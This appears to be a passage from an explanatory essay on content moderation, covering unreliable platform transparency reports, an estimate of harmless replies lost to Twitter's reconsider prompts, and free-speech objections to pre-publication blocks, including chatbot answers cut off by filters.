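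Comparing platforms is also risky because the figures they report can be unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports that eight platforms filed using the EU's common templates, covering the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with consistency and completeness, and some gave conflicting information in different places. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

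### Mistakes that leave no record

All of these figures come from decisions that users could challenge. They leave out harmless comments that people cancel after a prompt, because those people have no decision to appeal and nobody else knows the comments existed.

The Twitter experiment allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. Users in the prompt group wrote 212,848 replies that qualified for a prompt. If 5% of them were harmless, as the annotators' earlier verdicts suggest, about 10,600 harmless replies triggered a prompt. Users cancelled 9% of all prompted replies. If they cancelled harmless ones at the same rate, Twitter lost about 950 harmless replies in six weeks, or one for every 115 people in the group.

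That is a small loss compared with the roughly 44,000 offensive replies the prompt prevented, about 45 for each harmless one lost. The estimate may be too high, because people who had written something innocent may have been more willing to ignore the prompt. It would be too low if annotators had mistaken much friendly banter for abuse, and it leaves out harmless replies that people rewrote unnecessarily.

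Total replies stayed about the same in the experiment, but this doesn't show that nobody abandoned a harmless reply. The difference between the groups was uncertain by about 2.5 replies per user, while the estimated loss of harmless replies is less than 0.01 per user. To detect such a loss by counting all replies, Twitter would have needed tens of billions of people in each group.

A more practical test would use only flagged replies. Annotators could compare the number of harmless replies that the control group posted with the number that the prompt group posted unchanged. A shortfall in the prompt group would show how many harmless replies people had cancelled or rewritten. Annotators could instead judge the cancelled drafts directly, but the platform would then have to keep text that people had decided not to publish and show it to strangers.

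Neither method would count people who stop writing about a subject because they expect trouble. On a platform where everyone knows about the prompts, the control group may hold back too. Removing text afterwards also discourages people, as the TikTok creators who disguise harmless words show.

A chatbot answer that is cut off leaves a better record than a cancelled comment, because the operator has both the request and the unfinished answer and can have people check whether the filter was right. But the user may have no independent body to appeal to. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, covers only social platforms.

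### The free-speech objection

American courts are more suspicious of governments that ban speech before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint, than of governments that punish it afterwards. One reason is that the public can't judge whether a censor was right to block a text it hasn't read. Another is that the writer has to win permission to speak, whereas a censor who acts after publication has to justify interfering. The American rule restricts only governments, but both reasons also apply to a platform that hosts much of a country's political debate.

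Defenders of reconsider prompts reply that the writer can still post the original words with one more click. Twitter users did so 69% of the time. Katsaros and colleagues argue that people in the public debate are wrong to treat moderation and free speech as alternatives, since their prompt reduced offensive replies without making people reply less overall. This result is an average, so some writers may still have been discouraged, but it is good evidence against a general silencing effect.

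Even when a prompt lets people post anyway, it can deter harmless comments if it comes with a threat. Instagram's stronger warning told users that the company might remove or hide their comment, so some may have backed down to protect their accounts, even if they thought the comment was fair. Prompts can also treat people unequally while leaving everyone free to continue. If a classifier often mistakes African American English for abuse, its speakers will have to keep confirming that they meant what they wrote, while other people post without interruption.

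Blocks and holds take the choice away from the writer, so the objection applies to them in full. It also applies to some removals. If software deletes a post seconds after publication, almost nobody has read it, and the author is hardly better off than if the platform had blocked it. An author who gets a notice and a quick appeal after such a removal may even have more protection than one who can't challenge a block.

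Cutting off a chatbot's reply resembles censorship less closely than blocking a person's own writing does, because the user loses text that a machine wrote. But the loss can still affect what people say. A novelist whose murder scene stops halfway, or a campaigner who wants help with a leaflet about a banned drug, is using the chatbot to prepare their own speech.
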